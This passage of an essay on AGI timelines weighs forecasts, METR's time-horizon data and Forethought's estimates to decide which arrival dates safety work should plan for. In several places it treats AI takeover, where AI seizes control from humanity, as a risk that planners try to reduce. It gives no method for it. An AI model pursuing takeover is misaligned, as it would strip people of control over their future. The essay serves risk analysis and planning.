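That last comparison depends on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgement for the estimate that changed forecasts most in 2026.

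Lifland and colleagues checked their forecast against simpler methods. Extending the recent trend in AI's research skill gives a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, and extending the trend in how much AI staff say AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. Other people's forecasts moved in the same direction. Mowshowitz reports that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. But these people were reacting largely to the same METR assessment, so their forecasts are not independent pieces of evidence.

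### What the record can and can't show

Todd's comparison is also biased, much like early epidemic data subject to right truncation. In October 2026, a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too slow, but one that was too fast couldn't be proved wrong until the deadline. Todd's own prediction of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies, which may turn out too high, was still unresolved. This bias can't explain a score of 94% against a forecast of 32%, but it means the overall tally probably exaggerates how one-sided the errors were.

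Several of the questions also measure much the same thing. Computers can check answers in mathematics and programming, so both are well suited to reinforcement learning. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

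Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. Using internal figures from OpenAI and Google, Naam finds that estimates based on METR's horizons, at 80% reliability, are 33 times as long as the horizon for OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, real work would lag the benchmark by about a year and a half. That puts AGI further away, but it isn't a reason to expect AGI decades later. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark between June and October. If that continues, the lag will keep growing and the objection will become much stronger, though four months is a short period to judge from.

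Faster progress than expected should still raise the probability of fast-progress worlds. The forecaster in the first example gave them 30%. If results like those in Todd's table had a 60% chance of occurring in fast worlds and a 15% chance in slow ones, seeing them would raise that to 63%. If arrival by 2030 still has a 60% chance in fast worlds and 10% in slow ones, its overall probability rises from 25% to 42%, a big change that still leaves it less likely than not. Even if the forecaster became certain of fast progress, there would be a 40% chance of no arrival by 2030, because the goal may be further away than it looks.

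If we counted the mathematics and programming results as two separate pieces of evidence, each this strong, the probability of fast progress would rise to 87%. That would be a mistake if both results came from the same advance in training.

It would also be a mistake to move today's forecasts earlier simply because old ones predicted progress that was too slow. Forecasters have already revised their views. Todd had corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and forecast more accurately afterwards, so adjusting again for the same errors would count them twice.

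### A test for over-weighting

A reader can check a particular report, conference or reading list without knowing the true probabilities. Suppose a 40-page briefing describes two scenarios, AGI by 2030 and AGI in the ten years after that, and 26 of its pages (65%) are about a rapid takeoff.

The reader first lists the scenarios, including any the briefing left out, and assigns them probabilities that sum to 100%. The reader then estimates the chance of a rapid takeoff within each scenario and multiplies it by that scenario's probability.

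| Scenario | Chance of the scenario | Chance of rapid takeoff if it happens | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2030 | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| AGI from 2031 to 2040 | 35% | 30% | 10.5% |
| Later or never (not in the briefing) | 35% | 10% | 3.5% |
| Total | 100% | | 29% |

On these invented numbers, rapid takeoff has a 29% chance but takes up more than twice that share of the briefing's pages. The missing row matters because a reader who considered only the two scenarios in the briefing and rescaled them to 100% would have put the chance at 39%, which would have made the emphasis look less excessive.

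It helps to repeat the sum with other people's AGI forecasts. Someone closer to Kokotajlo's earlier median might give AGI by 2030 a 50% chance, and someone closer to Ord might give it 20%. If they divide the rest equally between the other two rows, the totals are 35% and 26%. Both are far below 65%, so people who disagree about the date can agree that the share of the briefing devoted to rapid takeoff is larger than its probability.

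That is misleading if the briefing is presented as a description of the most likely future. If its writers explain that they dwell on rapid takeoff because it would leave the least time to react, they have made a choice about priorities, which a reader can dispute separately. The same calculation can also show that a scenario gets too little weight. A government's ten-year budget forecast that never mentions AGI omits a scenario that, on these numbers, has a 30% chance of happening by 2030.

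## How much each arrival date should count in a plan

A planner can reasonably give an arrival date more attention than its probability suggests, if effort would do more good there. To work out how much more, the planner multiplies the probability of each date by the good an action would do if that date turned out to be right, and adds up the results:

value of an action = sum over all dates of P(date) × leverage(action, date)

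Suppose a foundation can pay for either an emergency response team or a training programme for young researchers. The technology has a 25% chance of arriving by 2030. If it does, the team would do 6 units of good and the programme 1. If it doesn't, the team would do 1 unit and the programme 3. The team is worth 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 1 = 2.25 units and the programme 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 3 = 2.5, so the foundation should pay for the programme. If the chance of arrival by 2030 were 30%, the team would be worth 2.5 and the programme 2.4, and the foundation should choose the team.

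The best option changes at a probability of about 29%, so this foundation needs a careful forecast. A foundation whose best option is the same at every plausible probability doesn't need to resolve when the technology will arrive.

The *decision weight* of an arrival date is its probability multiplied by its leverage (how much good effort does if the technology arrives then), rescaled so that all the weights sum to one. In the example with two kinds of world, 25 of 100 futures had an early arrival. If effort does three times as much good in each of those 25 as in each of the other 75, the 25 count as 75, and early arrival gets half the decision weight. Progress is fast in 18 of the early futures and 12 of the others, which together count as 3 × 18 + 12 = 66 out of 150. Fast-progress worlds therefore get 44% of the weight, although their probability is 30%.

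| Leverage if early, relative to later | Weight of early arrival | Weight of fast progress |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 10% | 22% |
| The same | 25% | 30% |
| 2 times | 40% | 38% |
| 3 times | 50% | 44% |
| 5 times | 63% | 51% |
| 10 times | 77% | 59% |

Fast progress never gets more than 72% of the weight, however high the multiplier, because 28% of early arrivals happen in slow-progress worlds.

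The table assumes leverage depends only on the arrival date, but it can also depend on how fast progress is. The emergency rules in the first section, for example, were useless if progress was fast. For an action that does no good in early arrivals with fast progress, three times the usual good in early arrivals with slow progress, and the usual good everywhere else, fast-progress worlds get only 12.5% of the weight. If leverage varies between worlds with the same arrival date, the planner has to weight those worlds separately.

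### A worked case with four periods

tlevin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, applies the rule to the years in which people will make the most important decisions about AI. Some of those decisions come before any given milestone and some come after it, so their dates differ from the arrival date. Greenblatt, for example, gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated by September 2028, but placed only 15% of "decision importance" before 2029. *Timelines to what?* multiplies Greenblatt's shares by rough guesses about leverage:

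| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Decision weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The multipliers move the earliest period from last place to first and the latest from first to last. They make work nine times as valuable in the earliest period as in the latest. tlevin admits that they may be totally wrong, since they come from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question. With multipliers of 2 and 1/2 in place of 3 and 1/3, the weights would be 32%, 26%, 21% and 21%, which is much closer to an even spread.

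### From weights to a division of effort

In the comments on *Which questions can't we punt?*, an essay about which questions people can leave for better AI to answer, Toby Ord assumes that returns to research are logarithmic, so each doubling of the total work on a problem adds the same amount of good. Under that assumption, total work is best divided in proportion to the decision weights. If early arrival has a 50% weight, half of the total work should go to it, but this doesn't mean that everyone should spend half their time on it.

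One person's best choice depends on what everyone else is doing. Suppose 100 people work on AI safety, 30 on early arrival and 70 on later arrival, and the two deserve equal weight. One more person adds 50/30 units of good by working on early arrival and 50/70 by working on later arrival, which is less than half as much. That person should work on early arrival full time, and so should the next several. But the weights must not already account for how many people work on each date. A planner who has tripled the leverage of early dates because few people work on them would count that shortage twice by making this comparison.

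Nobody seems to have measured how effort is currently divided among arrival dates. tlevin suspects the division isn't far from the weights above. Ord thinks AI specialists already lean heavily towards early dates, perhaps too heavily, while governments do too little about them.

### The case for early dates

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues for prioritising work on risks that might come early, other things being equal, because nobody knows when each risk will come, extra work has diminishing returns, and more people will probably work on the later risks before they arrive. For AI, it concludes that people may be investing too little in early scenarios, even if those are relatively unlikely, because there will be no time to address them later.

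If work on a problem has logarithmic returns, and people will have done 100 years of work by an early arrival and 1,000 by a later one, an extra year of work does ten times as much good in the early case. On that basis alone, a 25% chance of early arrival would get 77% of the decision weight.

Delaney adds in *What timelines to act on* that an early arrival is easier to plan for, because the methods, companies and governments will mostly be those of today. Greenblatt agreed in an early 2026 comment on Ord's essay about uncertain dates, and thought people also reason better about concrete, nearby problems. He wanted most people to focus on early dates, partly because he considered them fairly likely. He gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five.

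Both also mention the risk that if catastrophe is unlikely overall, most of its probability may come from unusually early arrivals. Delaney calls this argument "firefighting". Suppose catastrophe has a 20% chance if the technology arrives by 2030 and a 2% chance otherwise. If the chance of early arrival is 25%, early arrival accounts for about 77% of the total probability of catastrophe.

Finally, it is easier to switch from planning for an early arrival to planning for a later one than the other way round. If the technology hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, people who prepared for 2030 still have time to make a new plan. This is a reason to prepare for early dates first, but it doesn't apply to work that has to start now to be ready for a later date.

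Greenblatt expects most work that prepares for an early arrival to be useful, and to do little harm, even if the technology comes late. Another commenter was sceptical because AI companies have used the possibility of an early arrival to justify pushing ahead of their competitors.

### The case for later dates

People who want to influence AI may have far more money, staff and experience if it arrives later. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which pays for much AI safety work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, its resources would grow two- to sixfold from 2027 to 2035. But past growth is an uncertain guide. According to *Are short AI timelines really higher-leverage?*, the forum version of Forethought's note, committed funds grew by 37% a year from 2015 to 2021, or 24% without the money from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that later collapsed.

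More resources also raise a group's leverage less than they appear to. With logarithmic returns, what a group adds depends on its size relative to everyone else working on the problem. If the group and everyone else both grow sixfold, the group makes the same difference as before. Forethought expects governments and other institutions to spend more on AI risk if they have longer to notice it, so a group could grow quickly and still make less difference.

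The benefit of better understanding is harder to dismiss, because a later arrival gives researchers more years to study AI risks. They have only recently begun to analyse some of these risks, such as coups carried out with AI, in depth. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord listed several ways timing changes the value of work. Some favour waiting, because people see nearby problems more clearly, while others favour starting early on projects that grow or need many steps in sequence.

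Delaney notes that people who are still junior will have more influence later, and that political obstacles may pass. Someone who thinks the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to regulate AI may do more good by preparing for its successors. A later arrival may also offer a better chance of an excellent future, because people would have more time to prepare and could manage the change more wisely. Greenblatt was most sympathetic to this objection to focusing on early dates, but doubted that work towards an excellent future deserves a large share of the effort, or that it has more leverage later.

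Delaney finds the arguments for early dates slightly stronger and suggests acting on roughly the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which arrival has a 30% chance. If half the decision weight falls before that date, average leverage must be about 2.3 times (70/30) as high before it as after, which is a moderate multiplier. Delaney calls the suggestion very simplistic. It also can't suit everyone, because Delaney thinks that people now at leading AI companies should concentrate on very early dates and high-school students on later ones, even if they all have the same forecast.

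### Forethought's estimate

Forethought's note, by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, separates two ways to do good. People can reduce the risk of AI takeover, in which AI seizes control from humanity, or they can improve the future that follows if there is no takeover:

value of reducing takeover risk = reduction in risk × value of the future without takeover

value of improving the future = improvement × probability of avoiding takeover

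In each case, the planner's contribution is only one of the two terms. Arguments about leverage usually cover how much risk people could remove at each date but leave out how good the future would be if they succeeded.

To estimate the value of the future without takeover, MacAskill and Taylor assumed that nearly all of that value lies in futures close to the best possible, and that reaching one requires avoiding several failures over the next century. Each probability below is conditional on no takeover and on meeting the requirements in the rows above it.

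| Requirement | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure to reflect or to combine values | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
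| Value of the future, as printed | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

"Extreme concentration" means that fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. The other catastrophes are mainly wars and engineered pandemics. Values are good enough if the people who hold them would reach the right ones through careful reflection. The last requirement could fail if societies lock in their values too early, or if groups with different values can't reach agreements that benefit them all.

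Taylor's first row shows why the middle date is best. For 2027, Taylor gave China a 10% chance of a lead big enough to dominate everyone else, with a 50% risk of extreme concentration if it got one. The United States had an 85% chance of such a lead, with a 22% risk of a coup if it got one. The combined risk is 24%. For 2035, the American coup risk falls to 10%, because takeoff is probably slower and the world better prepared. For 2045, it falls to 7%, but China's chance of dominating rises to 50%, which more than cancels the improvement.

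On Taylor's printed values, the future without takeover is worth 1.29 times as much if the technology arrives in 2035 as if it arrives in 2027, and 1.93 times as much as if it arrives in 2045. On MacAskill's, the ratios are 1.54 and 1.58. Taylor's probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not the printed 0.14. Correcting this lowers the 1.93 to about 1.75 but leaves the order of the dates unchanged.

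Taylor's and MacAskill's absolute values for 2027 differ almost fivefold, mostly because MacAskill is much more pessimistic about people's values. That disagreement largely cancels in the ratios, but the ratios still depend mainly on the two vaguest rows, those on values and reflection. With only the rows on power and catastrophes, 2035 would be about 4% better than 2027 for Taylor and 6% better for MacAskill. Taylor describes the numbers in the values and reflection rows as "illegible guesses", and MacAskill was "particularly un-confident" about the last one.

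By these ratios, work that could cut the risk of a takeover by 1 percentage point given a 2035 arrival must cut it by more than 1.29 points (Taylor) or 1.54 points (MacAskill) given a 2027 arrival for the earlier date to offer more leverage. Forethought thinks well-informed researchers and policymakers who can start immediately plausibly meet this threshold and should focus on the shorter timeline.

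Funders can probably do more good if the technology arrives later. If it arrives early, they will have little time to start organisations or train researchers, so safety work would run short of skilled people before it ran short of money. If it arrives later, they can expand their grants gradually. Takeoff is also more likely to be slow, which could give them a long time to pay for safety research done by human-level AI. Forethought therefore advises funders to concentrate on dates nearer 2035.

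For people trying to improve the future rather than prevent a takeover, Forethought tentatively recommends planning for arrival around 2045. Takeover is probably less likely if arrival is that late, so an improvement has a better chance of lasting. If the chance of avoiding takeover were 60% with an early arrival and 90% with a late one, the same improvement would be worth 1.5 times as much with the late one. But Forethought is unsure whether people could achieve as large an improvement with a late arrival. They would understand the problem better, but today's AI safety community has close ties to the leading companies and could lose that influence if governments or Chinese developers took the lead.

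MacAskill and Taylor initially thought that later arrivals would have better futures, and changed their minds partly because they had underestimated how much China's prospects improve with time. They say 2027 could easily have ranked first if they had used a slightly different model or done the same exercise on another day. They consider their numbers less important than the general point that the value of success matters as well as its probability.

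The note also deliberately leaves out the probability of each date. Suppose a researcher could remove twice as much risk in 2027 as in 2035. On MacAskill's ratio, leverage would be 1.3 times as high in 2027 as in 2035 (2/1.54). But if 2035 were twice as likely as 2027, it would deserve more of the researcher's attention.

Both terms have changed since the note came out in January 2026. METR's November finding that AI was substantially speeding up research at Anthropic makes the early scenario more likely. But only about a year remains before that scenario's deadline, so someone starting today can do less about it than someone who started in January.

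### Counting a fast takeoff twice

Several of the arguments about leverage involve fast takeoff, so a planner can easily count it more than once. Suppose half of all early arrivals have a fast takeoff. Effort does 4 units of good in those, 2 in early arrivals with a slow takeoff, and 1 in later arrivals. Average leverage for early dates is then 3, so if early arrival has a 25% chance, early dates get half the decision weight. Now suppose a planner starts from that average of 3 and doubles it for fast-takeoff worlds because effort does twice as much good there. The average already includes that difference, and counting it again raises the weight on early dates to 60%.

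A planner can make the same mistake by counting overlapping reasons separately. Early arrivals may be riskier only because takeoff will be faster and institutions will have less time to respond, in which case these are not three separate reasons to favour early dates.

Forethought's estimate needs similar care, because a fast takeoff makes both extreme concentration of power and bad values in charge more likely. Suppose 60% of early arrivals have a fast takeoff. Suppose also that the chance of avoiding extreme concentration is 60% in a fast takeoff and 90% in a slow one, and that the chance of good enough values is 40% in a fast takeoff and 70% in a slow one. Averaging each row separately gives 72% and 52%. But only half of the futures that avoid extreme concentration have a fast takeoff, so the second figure should be 55%. Using 52% counts against the early date some fast takeoffs that the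 first row has already excluded.

MacAskill and Taylor made some allowance for this. Taylor lowered the figure for values in 2027 only a little, reasoning that the decision-makers had already avoided coups and a takeover. Taylor also thought that a society that gets through a fast takeoff has shown unusual competence and so should do better on the remaining requirements.

### Why high risk doesn't guarantee high leverage

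A planner needs the dates when extra effort would prevent the most catastrophes. These can differ from the dates when most catastrophes happen, which are what the firefighting argument gives.

People in this debate often picture a "logistic success curve", an S-shaped curve that is flat where success is nearly impossible or nearly certain and steep in between. If the chance of success is p, a little extra effort raises it in proportion to p(1 − p), so the same effort raises it about 25 times as much at 50% as at 1%. Karnofsky makes this point in *Success without dignity* and argues that effort is especially valuable now because AI could still go many different ways, not because disaster is nearly certain.

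On this curve, a riskier early date can have more leverage than a later one, the same leverage or less:

| Chance of success if early | Chance of success if later | Leverage if early, relative to later |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 5.3 times |
| 25% | 75% | The same |
| 5% | 50% | About one fifth |

An optimist and a pessimist can therefore agree that early arrival is more dangerous but reach opposite conclusions about which arrival dates to focus on. Greenblatt thinks riskier worlds offer more leverage for most kinds of work, but says this depends on his estimate of the risk.

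The value of survival also depends on the dangers that remain. The philosophy paper *High risk, low reward* argues that, across a range of assumptions, believing in high existential risk makes reducing that risk less valuable. In a simple model where humanity faces the same risk of extinction every century, getting through the present century is worth five centuries on average, including this one, if the risk is 20%, and fifty if it is 2%. Reducing this century's risk by one percentage point therefore gains an average of 5 years at the higher risk and 50 years at the lower.

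This matters less if AI is a single bottleneck, after which the risk stays low. Forethought's model lies in between, since preventing a takeover still leaves concentrated power, war and bad values to deal with.

### Conditioning on success

Some pessimists instead plan for the worlds in which things turn out well. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a 2022 essay, takes its advice from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is losing badly should stop trying to limit the damage, work out which cards could still win the game (the "outs"), and play as if one of them will come. Delaney lists this as a reason to plan for later arrival dates, because someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely may expect that AI came late in most of the worlds that survive.

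Considering only the futures that turn out well creates a selection effect like any other. Suppose the technology eventually arrives in all 100 futures from the earlier example, and that things turn out well in 20% of those where it arrives fast and early, 80% of those where it arrives slowly and late, and 50% of the rest.

| Futures counted | Share with early arrival | Share with fast progress |
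|---|---|---|
| All | 25% | 30% |
| Only those that turn out well | 11% | 15% |
| Only those that turn out badly | 49% | 56% |
| All, weighted by p(1 − p) | 26% | 33% |

Planning for success cuts the attention given to early arrival by more than half, while planning for failure nearly doubles it. Weighting each date by how much effort could change the outcome leaves that attention almost unchanged. In many of the successful futures, things would have turned out well without that effort.

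Firefighting, or planning for the worlds that fail, is roughly right if failure is rare at every arrival date. In that case p(1 − p), which measures how much effort matters, is close to the chance of failure. Playing to your outs, or planning for the worlds that succeed, is roughly right if success is rare at every date, because p(1 − p) is then close to the chance of success. Neither shortcut suits someone who thinks the odds are somewhere in the middle.

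### When planning for the useful worlds goes wrong

Assuming that one's work will matter is sound when designing a project, as with the emergency rules. Deciding whether to start the project also requires estimating the probability that it will matter.

Ord's discussion of *Which questions can't we punt?* centred on this difference. If there is a 50% chance that AI will do a hundred times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, Ord would halve the value of working on it now. At 90%, he would cut the value to about a tenth. A co-author of the essay replied that researchers should explicitly consider the worlds where AI help doesn't come in time, and ask how much leverage they have there. If the work does twice as much good in those worlds as it would on average, that cancels the 50% discount. Ord agreed that this was technically correct. He thought it was easy to do within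 a project, by imagining that no AI help is coming, but harder when choosing between projects.

Planners go wrong when they assume a condition holds and then ignore how likely it is. *Don't die with dignity* was a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned that people facing bad odds tend to assume whatever makes their plan work. One commenter recalled Yudkowsky saying that a person can do this about once before it becomes a bad idea. If a plan needs an early arrival, a cooperative government and an easy technical problem, and each has a 20% chance given the ones before it, all three hold in 0.8% of worlds. A plan that does 100 units of good only in those worlds has an expected value of 0.8 units, which is less than the 1 unit expected from a modest plan that does 2 units of good in half of all worlds.

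*Don't die with dignity* accepts the danger and distinguishes comfortable assumptions from things that must go right in any successful outcome. Working on one of those necessary things can make sense even if the others look unlikely. The distinction is useful, but it requires knowing what success needs, and several commenters doubted that anyone does. Unlike a card player, who knows every card in the deck, people working on AI don't know all the ways it could go well. Someone who stakes everything on the only way they can think of may ruin others they hadn't noticed.

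Considering only early arrival also hides the harm a project could do in other cases. Suppose a crash project would do 4 units of good if the technology arrives by 2030 and 2 units of harm otherwise, perhaps by speeding up a race between companies. A planner who considers only early arrival sees a gain of 4. But if the chance of early arrival is 25%, the project's expected value is 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 2 = −0.5, so the planner should not start it.

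A planner can check for self-deception by comparing decisions with different stakes. Suppose they think early arrival has a 25% chance but give it half the weight in decisions at work. When they decide whether to save for retirement or sign a ten-year lease, they should start again from 25% and adjust for the leverage each date has for that choice. If they have started to use 50% everywhere, they have let the plan change their forecast without any new evidence.

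## Plans that take years to pay off

A plan can aim at the right dates and still finish too late. A project's *lead time* is the time from its start until it has done most of its good. Emergency rules might take a few months to write, while a programme that trains researchers takes years, and the technology could arrive first.

If a project helps only by finishing before the technology arrives, its expected value is:

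value = V × P(T > L)

L is the lead time in years, V is the good the project does if it finishes in time, and P(T > L) is the chance that the technology takes longer than L years to arrive.

In early 2026 Toby Ord applied this reasoning to writing a book. He thinks a book needs about five years to have a real effect, which covers planning it, finding a publisher, writing it, waiting for publication, and at least another year for it to influence people. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so a book keeps 80% of the value it would have with no deadline. After his previous book, *The Precipice*, Ord thought there wasn't time for another, but he now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

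The book is worth less if the forecast is earlier. Greenblatt gave full automation of AI research a 50% chance within five years, which would leave the book half its value. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave an automated coder only a 10% chance of arriving after April 2030. If the book stopped being useful once an automated coder arrived, a book begun that August would keep less than a tenth of its value. But people may still read and act on books after AI can do all of a company's coding. The calculation should use the point at which the project stops being useful, which differs from one project to another.

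A long project can still be worth choosing after a large discount if it was much more valuable to begin with. Here are three invented projects under two invented forecasts. The forecast with later arrival gives a 97% chance of no arrival within one year, 80% within five and 60% within ten. The forecast with earlier arrival gives 90%, 50% and 25%.

| Lead time | Good done if in time | Expected good, later forecast | Expected good, earlier forecast |
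|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 5 years | 1.5 | 1.20 | 0.75 |
| 10 years | 2.5 | 1.50 | 0.63 |

The ranking reverses between the two forecasts. If the ten-year project did 5 units of good instead of 2.5, it would come first under both. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years, it remains their best about half the time once they allow for AI's arrival. His reason is that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best.

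V also has to be the project's value in the worlds where it finishes before the technology arrives, and slow-progress worlds are over-represented among those. In the example from the first section, the technology fails to arrive by 2030 in 75 of 100 futures, so a project that finishes at the end of 2030 keeps 75% of its value if it is equally useful under fast and slow progress. A guide that is useful only for coping with fast progress keeps 40%, because the technology arrives first in 18 of the 30 fast futures. A project that helps only if progress is slow keeps 90%.

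### Projects that grow

Some projects become more valuable the longer they run. In 2009 Ord and Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to charity. More than 10,000 people have joined in the 17 years since, and Ord thinks this has done thousands of times as much good as his own donations would have.

Whether to keep building such a project depends on how its growth compares with the hazard rate, the chance that the technology arrives in a given year. If an organisation grows by 20% a year and the hazard rate is 10%, another year of building multiplies its expected value by 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, so it should keep building. If the hazard rate is 20%, the multiplier is 0.96, and the organisation should start using what it has. At 20% growth, the break-even hazard rate is one in six.

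Over ten years, growth of 20% a year makes the organisation 6.2 times as large. With the 10% hazard, it has a 35% chance of getting those ten years, so its expected value is about 2.2 times what it started with. All of that value comes from the 35% of cases in which the technology arrives after the ten years. The founders would be right to build even though the technology would probably arrive sooner.

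### What to do now and what to leave for later

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) examined which kinds of work are better done early. Ord thought that research on a specific danger is usually better done later, because people see distant problems poorly. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer and then learn that another danger mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord called this nearsightedness and thought it could easily make early research on a specific danger worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

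Other work is more valuable when done early. The sooner people correct a mistaken direction, the less effort they waste. People who gain skills and influence early can use them for longer. An hour spent recruiting might eventually produce a hundred hours of other people's work, until the movement has reached everyone who is easy to persuade. So Ord recommended spending the next decade mostly on choosing directions, building skills and recruiting, and leaving more of the direct research to later decades. He made exceptions for early research that would show whether a danger was credible or attract academics to the subject.

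That advice relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, then 26 years away. Ord's own median for transformative AI is now 2038. The thresholds differ, but the dates are close, and twelve years have passed. By the 2014 reasoning, much more of the work should now be direct.

A year later Cotton-Barratt built two models of the same choice. The models compare extra safety work aimed at AI arriving "soon", within 20 years, with extra work aimed at AI arriving in the 50 years after that. Eight researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied the estimates for the first row, and five supplied them for each of the other rows.

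| Ratio | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of AI soon, relative to later | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work if AI comes soon, relative to later | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total work by the time AI arrives, later relative to soon | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| Work done so far, later relative to soon | 3 | 1 to 10 |

In the first model, work done today has no effect on how much work other people do. Returns are again logarithmic, so ten times as much total work makes each extra unit worth a tenth as much. Multiplying the first three medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so work aimed at an early arrival is about three times as valuable as work aimed at a later one, even though an early arrival is less than a quarter as likely.

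In the second model, work attracts more work. If someone raises the total done so far by 1%, it stays 1% higher until AI arrives, and with logarithmic returns that 1% does the same amount of good whenever AI arrives. The comparison therefore depends only on probability and on how much effort a 1% increase takes, which depends on the work already done. Multiplying the two factors gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work aimed at a later arrival is about 1.5 times as valuable as work aimed at an earlier one.

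Cotton-Barratt chose assumptions that err in opposite directions and expects the truth to lie in between. The estimates are also very loose, since combining the lowest answers in the first model gives a ratio of 0.12 and combining the highest gives 153. The firmest conclusions are that neither kind of work is clearly better by a factor of hundreds, and that work aimed at a late arrival should mostly try to attract more people.

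"Soon" meant before 2035, and many forecasters now expect AI to transform the world by then. If someone considers the two periods equally likely and keeps the other medians, the models give 15 and 3, so both favour the early period. Both do so whenever "soon" is more than a third as likely as "later". But the other medians are also eleven years old, and the amount of work on each problem has surely changed since then.

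A simpler argument supports the same order without any estimates of leverage. Say the technology will arrive in either three years or ten, and a team has a two-year project for each case. If the team starts with the early-date project, it finishes both in time. If it starts with the other, it finishes the early-date project after four years, which is a year too late if the technology arrives in three.

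This stops being true if the later-date project takes nine years. If the team waited, it would finish in year eleven, so it has to start now or give the project up. Hiring more people might not help. Ord compares such work to building a skyscraper, where builders must finish the structure of one storey before starting the next. He was less sure of this consideration than of the others, because business examples suggested delays of a couple of years at most. But some things do seem to take longer. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, and Ord didn't know what he meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. Someone who wants a new field to exist in 2036 can't safely wait until 2033 to start it.

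Delay also sets back projects that grow over time, even when their steps don't have to happen in sequence. At 20% growth a year, an organisation that starts two years late is 31% smaller than if it had started on time, at every later date until growth levels off.

Money is easier to save for later than working years, since it can earn interest until it is spent. Even so, *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, a study of how funders should spread their grants over time, concludes that they should probably be spending more now.

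### Dividing the work across a group

Two people with the same forecast can have good reasons to prepare for different dates. For example, in a year, an engineer at a leading AI company might be able to do 6 units of work that helps if AI arrives early or 2 units that helps if it arrives late, while a first-year student might be able to do 1 or 4. If each splits the year evenly between the two cases, together they do 3.5 units for an early arrival and 3 for a late one. If the engineer works only on early arrival and the student only on late arrival, they do 6 and 4. Together they are then better prepared for both cases, whatever probability they assign to each.

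Lead times strengthen this point, because the student can't do much before finishing a degree, and the engineer's contacts and knowledge of current systems may be of little use in 2040.

*Betting* on a date means preparing only for that date, while *hedging* means putting some effort into every plausible date, often with extra for the one when people would be least prepared. With diminishing returns, a group that hedges also does better on average. Suppose the good a group does in each case is the square root of the number of people working on it, and early arrival has a 30% chance. If all 100 members work on late arrival, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7. If 30 of them work on early arrival instead, it is 0.3 × 5.5 + 0.7 × 8.4, or about 7.5, and the group has something ready if the technology arrives early.

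The group can hedge across several arrival dates even if most of its members each bet on one. This asks a lot of the people who work on an unlikely date, because they may spend twenty years on work that will probably look like a waste. Cotton-Barratt points out that if AI had a 1% chance of coming soon and didn't, people would probably look back and think the chance had been effectively zero. A funder who wants the hedge to last should judge these people by the quality of their work and whether the date was worth covering, since the technology usually won't arrive on that date.

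### Deciding in advance when to change the mix

A group's forecast will change each year, but reassigning people every time would waste much of their work. The group can instead choose a few observable triggers and agree on what it will do if they occur.

A trigger has to come early enough for the response to finish. Suppose a group expects AI to transform research when METR's time horizon reaches ten working years, or 20,000 hours, and needs 18 months to move its staff onto emergency work. At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would double five times in those 18 months, a 32-fold increase. The group should therefore start moving staff when the horizon reaches 20,000/32, or about 625 hours. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, the horizon would reach that level in about 16 months.

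If the horizon began to double every two months, it would double nine times in 18 months, and the trigger would have to be set at 39 hours. A group that kept its trigger at 625 hours despite the faster pace would have less than a year to respond. It should define the trigger as an amount of time remaining on the current trend and recalculate the threshold in hours after each new measurement.

The group also needs a trigger in the other direction. It might agree to move ten of its forty staff to projects with long lead times if the horizon is still below 100 hours at the end of 2028. On the current trend, the horizon would pass 100 hours in mid-2027, so if it hadn't done so by the end of 2028, that would mean progress had slowed a great deal.

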